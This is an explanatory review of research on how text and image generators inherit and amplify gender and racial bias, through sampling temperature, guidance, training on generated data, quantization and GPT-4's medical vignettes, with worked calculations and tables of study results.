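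*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) reports that people who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender in 68% of the training images of female mechanics, but in only 30% of those of male mechanics. Suppose 20 of 100 pictures of mechanics show women and the rest show men. Leaving out the pictures whose captions state a gender would remove about 14 of the 20 women but only 24 of the 80 men, so the share of women would fall from 20% to about 10%.

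The same word can also refer to different kinds of people in captions and prompts. Many training captions containing the word "president" were about the heads of companies or sports clubs, while the prompt "a photo of the face of a president" mostly produced images of national leaders.

To find out how much these differences matter, Seshadri and colleagues tested 62 occupations with four short prompts and generated 500 images for each combination. They compared these with 500 training images per occupation, using CLIP to classify the people as men or women. They measured |G − 50| − |T − 50|, where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. For an occupation with a male majority in both sets, this equals the increase in the share of men. They left out occupations where the majority gender differed between the two sets.

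| Training images used for comparison | Prompts | Average amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Any image whose caption names the occupation | Four short prompts | 12.57 points |
| Only captions that do not state a gender | Four short prompts | 8.66 points |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompt | Four short prompts | 6.76 points |
| Similar captions that do not state a gender | Four short prompts | 4.35 points |
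| Any image whose caption names the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 points |

The last figure is low partly because many captions state the gender, and the model followed them in 98% of cases. For captions that did not state it, the amplification was 2.05 points. Even those captions often contained other clues, such as a beard or a type of clothing, so this test gives a lower limit for the amplification ordinary users would see.

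The 4.35 points that remained after matching depended on the prompt's wording. The figure was 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of a [occupation]" and 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of a [occupation]", and the 1.11 points could be due to chance. Some of the remainder may come from the text encoder, CLIP, whose own training data are not public.

The generated engineers are just as male when the matched figure is low, but a low figure suggests that most of the skew was already present in the part of the training data that short prompts resemble. A developer could therefore add many pictures captioned "female engineer", balance the dataset overall, and still get mostly men from the prompt "an engineer". Writers probably also tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, since "male nurse" is a more common phrase than "female nurse". This may partly explain why Thaler and colleagues found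 even fewer women in the base OLMo model's texts than in its training data.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) examined the link between data and output on a larger scale. They labelled the apparent gender of people in nearly 108 million web images, then calculated the share of women for each of more than 2,000 words for types of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner". A linear model based on these shares accounted for about 64% of the variation in the share of women in Stable Diffusion's images for the same words.

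This is good evidence that the balance of the data largely determines which words produce women and which produce men. But it does not measure amplification, because a model that doubled every word's distance from an equal split would still fit a straight line perfectly. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that the unexplained variation could come from amplification or from more indirect patterns in the data, such as words that often occur together.

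### Temperature in language models

A setting called temperature controls how closely a language model's choice of the next word follows the probabilities it has assigned. The program that runs the model raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

new p(word) = p(word)^(1/T) / sum of p^(1/T) over all words

At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. Lower temperatures favour the likelier words, and developers often use them to make answers more consistent.

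Suppose a model is writing about a patient and has reached the first pronoun. It gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40%, exactly as in its training data. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares both numbers, giving 0.36 and 0.16. The new probability of "he" is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%.

| Temperature | "He" | "She" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
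| 0 (always the likeliest word) | 100% | 0% |

The rest of the text usually keeps the first pronoun, so that one choice can determine the patient's gender. At a temperature of 0, a model that had learned the 60:40 split perfectly would write only about men. By the formula above, the amplification would be 40 points, even though none of it came from training.

Low temperature can even create an imbalance where the model has none. Suppose the model first chooses a patient's name, and men's and women's names each have a total probability of 50%. Three men's names have probabilities of 25%, 15% and 10%, while ten women's names have 5% each. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to total 100%. Squaring shrinks small probabilities the most, so the men's names now have a combined probability of 79%. At a temperature of 0, every patient has the same man's name. A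 group that a model describes in many different ways can therefore appear less often than an equally likely group that it describes in a few standard ways.

A common alternative is to discard unlikely words. In one version, the program keeps only as many of the most likely words as it needs to reach a chosen total probability, such as 90%. If "he" has a probability of 92% and "she" has 8%, the program keeps only "he", so "she" can never appear.

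These calculations are exact for a single choice, but their effect on a whole text depends on where in the text the model chooses a person's gender or race. If the user's prompt already states the gender or race, there is little left for temperature to amplify.

### Guidance in image generators

Image generators have a comparable setting called the guidance scale. During training, developers hide the caption from some of the examples, so the network learns to remove noise both with and without a prompt. When it generates an image, it makes both predictions at every step and exaggerates the difference between them:

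guided prediction = unprompted prediction + w × (prompted prediction − unprompted prediction)

Here w is the guidance scale. When w is 1, guidance is off and the model uses only the prompted prediction. Higher values make images match the prompt more closely but vary less. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is usually set to 7.5, Stable Diffusion 3 to 7, and FLUX.2, a recent generator from Black Forest Labs, to 4.

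In theory, guidance changes the probability of an image x as follows:

guided probability of x ∝ p(x) × [p(x | prompt) / p(x)]^w

The ratio in brackets shows how much the prompt raises or lowers the probability of that image. Suppose half of the people in unprompted images are men, and the prompt "a surgeon" raises this to 70%. The odds of a man rise from 1 to 70/30, or 2.33. With a guidance scale of 3, the formula cubes this ratio to give odds of 12.7, or a share of about 93%. A scale of 5 would give about 99%.

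This calculation is idealised because it treats all images of men as equally suited to the prompt, when some look more like surgeons than others. A real generator also doesn't sample exactly from the formula's distribution, because it combines two imperfect predictions at each step. The formula implies that a guidance scale of 7.5 would turn 70% into 99.8%. In Seshadri and colleagues' matched comparison, Stable Diffusion 1.4 amplified bias by only about 4 points on average, so the real effect in that model was probably much smaller.

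In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of guidance. They first trained a small model on handwritten digits in two colours. The share of red ranged from 20% for one digit to 80% for another, so the correct share for each digit was known. With guidance off, the generated shares were about 2 percentage points from the training shares. The gap widened as guidance increased, and about two thirds of the increase came between the two lowest settings.

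They also tried an older form of guidance, in which a separate classifier steers the image. When they trained the classifier on data with the colours reversed, the same diffusion model's output moved in the opposite direction. This is strong evidence that guidance itself can amplify bias, at least in a simple model.

Their tests on people covered 25 occupations, with four wordings each. They compared images generated at a low and a high guidance scale, and used US workforce figures to decide which gender was the majority in each job.

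| Occupation–wording pairs in which more guidance increased the majority's share | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly male occupations | 75.0% | 96.2% |
| Mostly female occupations | 70.8% | 39.6% |

In FLUX.2, guidance usually increased the share of men in mostly female occupations too. The formula may explain this, because guidance exaggerates the difference from the unprompted images, whatever their gender balance. Suppose 60% of the people in unprompted images are women and a prompt lowers this to 55%. With a guidance scale of 3, the share of women would fall to about 45%, so most of the people would be men.

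Kim and colleagues found signs of such an imbalance in both models. In FLUX.2, guidance tended to reduce the share of women if that share started below about 63%, and to increase it if it started above. When they shifted the unprompted prediction towards men, the turning point moved to 50% and the difference between the two kinds of occupation narrowed. Neither model's training data are public, but they suggest that developers may have caused the imbalance by adding more women to the data. If so, an attempt to reduce bias made the output more male at the settings people normally use.

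Kim and colleagues looked at four racial groups in Stable Diffusion 3 and found that guidance favoured the largest group in some occupations and disadvantaged it in others.

### Steps, noise and depth

Guidance is one of several settings that users can change without retraining the model. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) tested whether other settings also affect bias. They trained diffusion models on datasets with a known bias, including images of digits in which each digit usually had its own background colour, and faces in which nearly all young people were women and nearly all old people were men. They then changed one setting at a time and counted how many generated images followed the pattern.

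The same trained model could produce more or less bias than its training data. The digit model's images followed the pattern less often than the training images did when guidance was weak and there were few noise-removal steps, but more often when guidance was strong. Using more steps also tended to increase the bias. Roos and colleagues suggest that using few steps causes calculation errors, which occasionally divert an image from the majority pattern.

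They had expected random noise to have a similar effect, since it also pushes the process off its usual path. But adding more noise along the way increased the bias. The noise had an effect only in the middle of the process, probably because that is when the model determines the colour. Their explanation is that an image can jump either way but is more likely to land on the majority pattern, because more paths lead there.

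Roos and colleagues also prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 with "A portrait photo of a lawyer", using between 6 and 250 steps. As the number of steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, which cut the share of women by about three quarters. Image quality scores stopped improving well before the bias stopped growing. The researchers did not estimate the share of men in comparable training images, so the test shows that the number of steps changes the bias, but not that the output was more biased than the training data.

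Redesigning models to generate in very few steps does not have a single predictable effect on bias. *DefaultShift* (2026) tested four such models on 32 occupations. Its measure of gender amplification was 0.070 for a Turbo version, almost exactly zero for two others, and slightly negative for the fourth.

A network's design may also amplify bias. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) trained models of different depths, with between two and six encoding blocks, which are groups of layers that compress the image into a more abstract form. The training data was CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which 58.32% of the people are women. Each model generated 10,000 images.

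| Encoding blocks | Women in the output | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.67% | 1.35 points |
| 3 | 60.82% | 2.50 points |
| 4 | 62.78% | 4.46 points |
| 5 | 69.64% | 11.32 points |
| 6 | 71.15% | 12.83 points |

These models took no prompts, so neither guidance nor a mismatch between captions and prompts can explain the result. Deeper models usually also have more weights, so Hakemi and colleagues trained a two-block model with about as many weights as the six-block one. Its output was 59.15% women, which suggests that depth matters and size alone does not. They found the same pattern in models trained on two handwritten digits in unequal proportions.

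They attribute this to deeper networks merging similar training examples into one general pattern, which tends to resemble the majority. A simple calculation shows how this could work. If 60% of a population are women, about 65% of random groups of three will have a female majority, as will about 73% of groups of nine. A model that represented each group by its majority would therefore overrepresent women, and more so with larger groups.

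The experiment is better controlled than any comparison with web captions, but it used small models and narrow datasets. The difference for the two-block model is barely larger than chance would produce in 10,000 images. Random variation between training runs could also have affected the larger figures. No comparable test exists for commercial generators, which differ in many respects besides depth. If developers used the six-block model's pictures to train another model, the new model's training data would include the extra 13 points.

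### When the prompt leaves gender or race open

A prompt such as "a doctor" does not specify the doctor's sex, but a realistic picture usually has to show a man or a woman. The model fills in the missing detail from what it has learned, and its settings can then exaggerate the result. Researchers can find the model's default by generating hundreds of images from the same prompt and counting how many show each group. They can also remove one detail from a detailed prompt. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) did this with 27 image generators, leaving out the person's sex, occupation, or ethnicity or nationality to see what each system would fill in.

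Recent commercial image generators still have strong demographic defaults. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image four general descriptions of a person and requested 400 photorealistic images for each. Face-analysis software classified about 96% of the people from each model as white, but the models' gender defaults were almost opposite.

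| Prompt | Men in GPT Image 1.5 | Men in Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four prompts | 70.6% | 6.3% |

Changing "a human being" to "someone" reversed the majority in GPT Image 1.5, so testing only one wording could have led to the wrong conclusion. The balance of men and women in web images alone also does not easily explain the female default in Google's model, because Girrbach and colleagues found more men than women in their web collection (about 42% and 35% of the people, with the rest unclear or mixed). Google's training data, later fine-tuning or settings could each have produced the default, and outsiders cannot test which did.

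Open image generators mostly show men when prompted about work. Porikli and Porikli (2025), in *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, found that Flux-1, an earlier model in the FLUX family, showed men in 98% of images for high-income roles such as doctor and engineer, and in 79% for low-income roles such as janitor and waiter. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the figures were 94% and 85%.

The way researchers summarise images can also amplify a default. In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) combined many SD-XL images for each of 40 social roles and occupations into a single portrait, using the median value of every pixel. Software classified only six of the 40 portraits as women. But a median tends to follow the majority, so a role with 60% men could produce a clearly male portrait. Men were probably the majority for most of these prompts, but the result doesn't show that they made up 85% of the people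 in the images.

Newer models are not consistently more or less biased. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) found that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had less gender bias on average than earlier versions, but a slightly higher share of white people in its images than version 1.5. The paper also reports that the newer model's results depended more on the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 13.3 points across five wordings, compared with 9.6 for version 1.5.

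That last comparison is weak, because each percentage came from only 20 images. If a model showed men half the time whatever the wording, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. This random variation shrinks when nearly all the images show the same gender, so a less biased model can look more sensitive to wording even if it is not.

Whether a model appears to exaggerate bias again depends on what its output is compared with. *BAFIS* (2026) compared the output of several generators with German employment statistics and did not find that they exaggerated gender differences overall. In technical and engineering jobs, all but one showed a smaller male majority than the real workforce has. The generators could still have amplified bias in their training data, which the comparison did not include.

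A model's defaults can also persist when a user asks for something else. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,831 sets of three prompts, and each set describes one scene. One prompt leaves a detail such as gender or race open, one requests the stereotype, and one requests its opposite. When the prompt left the detail open, Alibaba's Qwen-Image showed the stereotype in 52% of images and the opposite in 5%.

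Those figures overstate how often ordinary prompts produce stereotypes, because the researchers kept only scenes for which Qwen-Image had already produced stereotyped images. That was about a third of the original 4,705 scenes, according to one of the two models used to judge the images. The selected scenes also produced stereotyped images in GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana 2 and Stable Diffusion 3, which were not used in the selection. All three averaged between 3.1 and 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 is the most stereotyped.

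In scenes where all three of Qwen-Image's open-prompt images showed the stereotype, the model followed 97% of explicit requests for the stereotype but only 54% of explicit requests for the opposite. It drew the stereotype anyway in 31% of the images for the opposite request. For example, it drew a man in every sampled image for "a woman mover helping with relocation". The gap remained when Dai and colleagues generated new images, and Stable Diffusion 3 showed a similar pattern. Users therefore cannot always correct a strong default by asking for the opposite.

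## Does bias grow when models are trained on generated data or compressed?

Bias can grow when developers train a model on text or images that another model generated, but in some experiments it shrinks or stays level. It keeps growing from one model to the next only if each model exaggerates the imbalance in its training data. Compression has a less consistent effect. Storing a model's weights at lower precision tends to make its written answers somewhat more stereotyped and less fair, mainly when the precision is very low.

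### How generated data passes on a bias

Developers may train or test models on synthetic data, which another model generates, when real data are private or scarce. For example, privacy rules may stop a hospital from sharing patient notes, and it may have only a handful of notes about a rare disease. In *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data*, Tiwald and Ebert (2021), who worked for a company that sells synthetic data, present it as a way to share realistic records without exposing individuals. Security agencies have similar reasons to use it, since images of faces are personal data too. Airports use facial recognition at check-in, and police use it to monitor crowds. In *Real Risks of Fake Data*, Whitney and Norman (2024) warn that synthetic data for facial recognition can make a dataset look more diverse than it is and let developers avoid asking people for consent.

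The model that generates the data is often called the teacher, and the model trained on it the student. Training makes the student more likely to give the teacher's answers, biased or not. If 80% of the heart disease patients in the teacher's generated data are men, the student learns that proportion, even if the hospital's own patients are evenly split. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that generated text tends to leave out rare perspectives, so a student can exaggerate its teacher's bias.

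Developers can also use generated data to reduce a bias, but they have to know which bias to constrain. *Beyond Privacy* (2023) describes how constraining a generator can produce fair data from unfair records. Tiwald and Ebert did this with American census records, keeping most relationships in the data while controlling for gender and racial bias.

### Mixing generated and real examples

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model learns from a mixture of real text and its own output. They had Llama 3.1 8B write short biographies and answer survey questions about values, then fine-tuned the same model with LoRA. Generated examples made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the training data. The real data were biographies of people in six professions, balanced between men and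 women, and survey answers from Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish cultures.

The researchers used six kinds of prompt to introduce bias. Some stated a person's gender or culture, some combined several such details, and others only implied them through a name. Half of the prompts described one person, and half made the model compare two, for example by asking for a biography of "the outstanding one". A seventh, neutral prompt asked for a biography of a nurse or a professor.

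They then tested the fine-tuned models on ten tasks, which fall into six groups:

| Task | Effect of adding generated examples |
|---|---|
| Recognising a profession from a biography | Accuracy rose for men and fell for women |
| Recommending a salary | Salaries rose for both, but more for men |
| Choosing one of eight job candidates by name | Spanish names gained and Arabic names lost |
| Detecting prejudice and abuse, such as misogyny | Performance generally fell |
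| Detecting spam, hate speech, and offensive or vulgar language | Performance generally improved when 10% or 20% of the examples were generated |
| Writing stories about named characters | Negative adjectives became rarer for Spanish names, but more common for Arabic names at 20% and 50% |

Li and colleagues suggest three kinds of misalignment as causes:

- **Values.** The model's answers to survey questions differed from those of real people, and the mismatch was larger for Arabic and Chinese cultures than for Portuguese and Spanish ones.
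- **Groups.** The neutral prompt did not produce equal numbers of men and women.
- **Distributions.** The model usually represented generated text differently from real text internally, which suggests differences in style or content.

The results do not straightforwardly support the second explanation. Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for every profession except architect, yet the fine-tuned model became worse at recognising women's professions. How the biographies described women may have mattered more than how many there were. Because the comparison was with real data alone, some of the damage could also come from generated text being repetitive or artificial, whether or not it was stereotyped.

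Repeating the process widened the salary gap. Each round mixed new real biographies with an equal number generated from the neutral prompt. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, while accuracy at recognising professions eventually fell for both.

However, the direction depended on the model. When the researchers replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with generated ones, GPT-4o-mini's recommended salaries fell for men and rose for women. Four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 shifted towards men, as Llama had, while a DeepSeek model shifted towards women. Li and colleagues suspect that post-training had already made GPT-4o-mini favour women and that its own output reinforced this. None of these experiments compared base models, so they cannot show whether the biases began in pre-training.

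### When the student differs from its teacher

In an earlier study, *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) found that student models do not simply copy their teachers' biases. They had two teachers, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, answer 52,000 ordinary instructions that did not focus on social groups. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B as students on each set of answers.

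Some student models became less biased even when they learned from a more biased teacher. When Llama 2 13B learned from Llama 2 7B, its bias scores on a question-answering test fell in most categories, but its disability bias score rose from 7.71% to 13.88%. Toxicity, meaning insulting or hateful language, rose by at least 8% in five of the six student-teacher combinations, with a maximum increase of 40%. One possible reason, according to Shimabucoro and colleagues, is that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can make a model forget some of its safety training.

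A student can behave differently from its teacher because the generated answers contain only part of the teacher's behaviour. Answers about recipes or spreadsheets may never show the teacher's associations with disabled people, but training on them still changes weights that affect the student's associations. A hospital therefore cannot infer a student's bias from its teacher's scores. All three models are now old, and nobody has shown that newer ones change by similar amounts.

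### A feedback loop in numbers

A feedback loop arises when each new model trains on the previous model's output. Suppose men make up 60% of the patients in a hospital's records for some disease, 10 points more than an equal split. Assume each model multiplies its training data's distance from an equal split by 1.2. The first model learns from the real records and writes about men 62% of the time. A second model trained only on that output writes about men 64.4% of the time, and so on.

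| Model | Factor 1.2, only generated data after the first model | Factor 1.2, half real data | Factor 0.8, only generated data after the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 62.0% | 58.0% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 63.2% | 56.4% |
| 3 | 67.3% | 63.9% | 55.1% |
| 4 | 70.7% | 64.4% | 54.1% |
| 5 | 74.9% | 64.6% | 53.3% |

Bias grows here because the factor is assumed to stay above 1. A factor of 1 would keep the share of men at 60%, and a factor below 1 would shrink the imbalance. If half of the training data are always real, the share of men levels off at 65%, because the real records move each new model back toward the real share.

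Small groups can still disappear from the data when the factor is 1. If a group makes up 1% of patients, a random batch of 100 generated records will include no one from that group about 37% of the time. A model trained only on such a batch cannot learn anything about the group.

Whether the factor exceeds 1 depends partly on how the developer generates the data. *Data Feedback Loops* found that amplification is closely linked to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. Low temperature and strong guidance stop outputs from behaving this way, as did greater network depth in the image generators that Hakemi and colleagues trained.

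### Do real models follow the loop?

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) report the clearest growth of bias in a language model. They trained Qwen2.5 0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 professions, then trained it for five rounds on generated ones. The model wrote these either by continuing the first 30 word-pieces of a real biography or by imitating three examples. Depending on the run, each round trained either the previous round's model or a new copy of the original model.

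The bias test used a separate set of real biographies. For each one, the model chose between two professions. The gap is the typical difference, in percentage points, between the model's accuracy for men and for women in the same profession.

| Generated text | Model trained in each round | Gap before | Highest gap | Gap after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues a real opening | Previous round's model | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
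| Imitates three examples | Previous round's model | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Continues a real opening | Fresh copy | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Imitates three examples | Fresh copy | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gap grew in every setting at first, but not steadily. It returned almost to its starting point in only one setting, where the model's score on a general-knowledge test had fallen from 42% to 25%, about the same as guessing. The gap therefore probably shrank because the model was damaged, not because it had become fairer.

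Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before other abilities decline noticeably. The results of the first round support this, since the gap rose by at least 2.7 points in every setting while the general-knowledge score fell by less than two. A developer who monitored only general performance could miss the increase in bias.

Results for single professions varied too much to be reliable. In one setting, the model recognised female nurses better than male nurses by 8 points in the third round, 49 in the fourth and 12 in the fifth. Results also depended on the test. In the setting that ended with the largest gap, the CrowS-Pairs score for gender fell from 57.8% to 55.6%, so bias appeared to fall slightly when measured by sentence preferences.

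*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) also found that bias grew over repeated training. But Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, found no general pattern in image classifiers. They mixed real and generated images for up to ten generations and compared accuracy across subgroups, such as digits of different colours. When the starting images had biased colours, the bias did not grow much. On a set of everyday objects and animals, some gaps between subgroups narrowed in classifiers trained from random weights. Classifiers that began with pre-trained weights more often became both less accurate and less fair.

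Zhang and colleagues propose a growth factor like the one in the example above. They conjecture that it depends on the original data, the quality and balance of the generated images, and the classifier's ability to resist bias. Their subgroups were not groups of people, so the results are only indirect evidence about social bias.

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, tested social bias directly. They took about 2.8 million captioned web images and replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of them with images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the same captions. They then trained OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on each mixture three times and averaged the results.

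As the share of generated images rose, OpenCLIP's accuracy in finding the right picture for a caption differed more between age groups and less between men and women. The gap between lighter and darker skin stayed level. Half of all comparisons showed no clear trend. In a second experiment, two systems were trained to write captions. A measure of how much skin-tone bias each system added to its captions rose from 1.1 to 3.1 in one and started and ended at 2.2 in the other.

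Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for why bias did not grow consistently. The real images were already very unbalanced, with 3,166 lighter-skinned and 318 darker-skinned people in one labelled sample, so biased generated images may have changed little. Stable Diffusion also often blurred faces, which could have made gender and age harder to learn, but better generators would remove this limit on bias.

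The use of real captions may be a third reason. Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion amplified gender bias much less with training captions than with short prompts, so a developer who generates training images from prompts such as "a doctor" could get a more biased dataset. The replacement experiment also covered only one round, so it cannot show what would happen if the new models generated the next dataset.

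### Storing weights at lower precision

Quantization makes a model smaller by rounding its weights. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits (binary digits). With 8 bits a weight can take only 256 different values, with 4 bits only 16, and with 3 bits only 8. In the simplest version, the developer chooses a step size s and rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple:

rounded weight = s × round(w / s)

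If s is 0.1, a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2 and one of 0.26 becomes 0.3. At 4 bits, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 4 gigabytes instead of 16. A hospital or police force could then run the model on its own cheaper hardware instead of sending confidential records to an outside company. Each rounding error is small, but together they can change which of two similarly likely answers the model gives.

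*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) compared four post-trained models with versions compressed in seven settings, from 8-bit weights down to 3-bit. Some settings also rounded the activations. The table gives results for two of the models compressed with AWQ, a method meant to protect the most important weights.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B: original | 4-bit | 3-bit | Qwen2.5 14B: original | 4-bit | 3-bit |
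|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions (0 is unbiased) | 3.8 | 7.0 | 13.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Gap between men and women in predictions of high income | 6.1 | 0.4 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Preference for stereotyped sentences (50 is unbiased) | 73.4 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 74.8 | 75.1 | 73.3 |
| Toxic continuations | 88.9% | 76.6% | 52.4% | 56.5% | 50.4% | 19.4% |
| Sentiment (100 is always positive) | 74.3 | 68.8 | 66.0 | 88.4 | 88.6 | 87.9 |
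| General knowledge | 63.1% | 64.8% | 42.6% | 79.7% | 78.7% | 74.6% |

**Stereotyping and unfair choices in written answers tended to rise.** One test asked questions that did not contain enough information to identify the right person, so the correct answer was that nobody could tell. Llama's tendency to choose the stereotyped person more than tripled when it was compressed to 3 bits, while Qwen's did not change. In another test, all four models became less likely to choose "Prefer not to answer" when asked which demographic group should receive a benefit.

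Compression slightly reduced the models' preference for stereotyped sentences. Marcuzzi and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty rather than weaker stereotypes, because compression made the models less certain about stereotyped and non-stereotyped sentences alike. An agency that tested a compressed model only with sentence pairs could conclude that the model had become fairer when its answers had become more biased.

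**Toxicity fell sharply in most models, and sentiment changed less.** The original toxicity figures are high because the researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, so the same fall may not occur in ordinary use. Differences in toxicity between demographic groups rarely changed by more than 5 points. Sentiment usually stayed level or moved towards neutral.

Compression to 8 bits generally left bias close to its original level. With a different method, GPTQ, however, Llama's gender gap in income predictions rose from 6.1 to 13.8 points at 8 bits, though its general knowledge barely changed. That test had only 200 prompts, and the researchers ran each model once, so much of the change in this measure could be due to chance. The larger losses at 3 bits are easier to interpret, but they often came with a general decline in ability.

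These comparisons also do not show where the added bias came from. Post-training usually changes a base model's weights only slightly, so coarse rounding could in principle erase some of those changes and bring back associations from pre-training. Testing this would require comparing the compressed assistants with their base models, which Marcuzzi and colleagues did not do.

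## How does inherited bias appear in medical text written by models?

When writing about imaginary patients, both general assistants and models fine-tuned on clinical cases have made too many of them men. Models also often assign nearly all patients with a disease to a group that has a higher risk of it. Pre-training is a likely source, but the main studies did not compare a medical model with its base model on the same writing task. Comparisons with training text suggest that models do not simply repeat how often the text mentions each group alongside a disease.

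### GPT-4's imaginary patients

Medical schools use short invented cases, called vignettes, to teach students how diseases present. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, stereotyped patients when it wrote such cases. They wrote ten prompts asking for formats such as a case report or a one-line summary, and ran each prompt 100 times for each of 18 conditions. They then compared the 1,000 vignettes for each condition with American statistics.

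*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) later tested the assistant version of OLMo 7B with the same prompts. The table compares both models with real patients for multiple sclerosis and for sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs.

| Condition and group | GPT-4 | OLMo 7B assistant | American patients |
|---|---|---|---|
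| Sarcoidosis, Black patients | 97% | 69% | 38% |
| Sarcoidosis, women | 84% | 98% | 64% |
| Multiple sclerosis, women | 96% | 94% | 76% |

GPT-4 and OLMo both exaggerated real demographic differences. For conditions that affect men and women about equally, such as colon cancer, GPT-4 wrote mostly about men. In OLMo's text, 92% of colon cancer patients were men. GPT-4 also underrepresented Hispanic and Asian patients, except for hepatitis B and tuberculosis, where it overrepresented them.

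Low temperature does not explain GPT-4's skew. It can turn a moderate preference into an extreme one, but Zack and colleagues found little difference between temperatures from 0 to 1. Asking GPT-4 to consider how common the disease was in each group also changed little, and asking it to avoid bias produced too many women and Black patients for every disease.

The researchers also gave GPT-4 19 teaching cases and changed only the patient's gender and race. In seven of them, the position of the correct diagnosis in GPT-4's list of diagnoses changed significantly. In one case, a sexually active teenager had a sore throat caused by glandular fever. GPT-4 ranked glandular fever first for every white patient, but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. For the others it ranked gonorrhoea first. No group had worse results in every case, so averaging across the cases could have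 hidden these differences.

### Newer models on the same test

Models that work through a problem step by step before answering have not done better. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on the same 18 conditions. It counted the conditions for which a group's share of the vignettes differed from its real share by more than 20 percentage points.

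| Model | Conditions with a large error for race | Conditions with a large error for gender | Median excess of Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 15 points |
| o3-mini | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 44 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 31 points |

The GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study, so the comparison is not exact. But Docking and colleagues asked for American patients, which should have brought the newer models closer to American statistics.

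In the 20 DeepSeek-R1 vignettes whose reasoning was also examined, the model chose a patient by noting that the disease was "more prevalent in" some group, without giving any figures. This suggests that the exaggeration arises because each prompt asks for one patient and the model picks the most typical one. A model that did this every time would write 1,000 vignettes about women with multiple sclerosis, although a quarter of real patients are men, even if it would give the correct percentage when asked. However, 20 vignettes from one model are too few to show how often this happens.

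GPT-4o showed slightly less gender bias than GPT-4 when writing about heart disease. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) had each model write 15,000 cases about 15 cardiovascular conditions. GPT-4 overrepresented men in 14 of the conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. GPT-4o overrepresented men in 11, by an average of 19 points, and women in the other four. Even so, 93% of GPT-4o's heart attack patients were men, compared with about 61% of real patients.

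Krieger and colleagues then took 50 real patient notes, made a male and a female version of each, and asked GPT-4o for ten possible diagnoses. The correct diagnosis ranked significantly lower for women in eight cases and for men in three. The largest difference was for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery, which had an average position of 9.1 for the woman and 6.2 for the man. Some other differences matter less. For one type of heart attack, the average positions were 10.9 and 10.5 in a list of ten, so GPT-4o nearly always missed the diagnosis in both versions.

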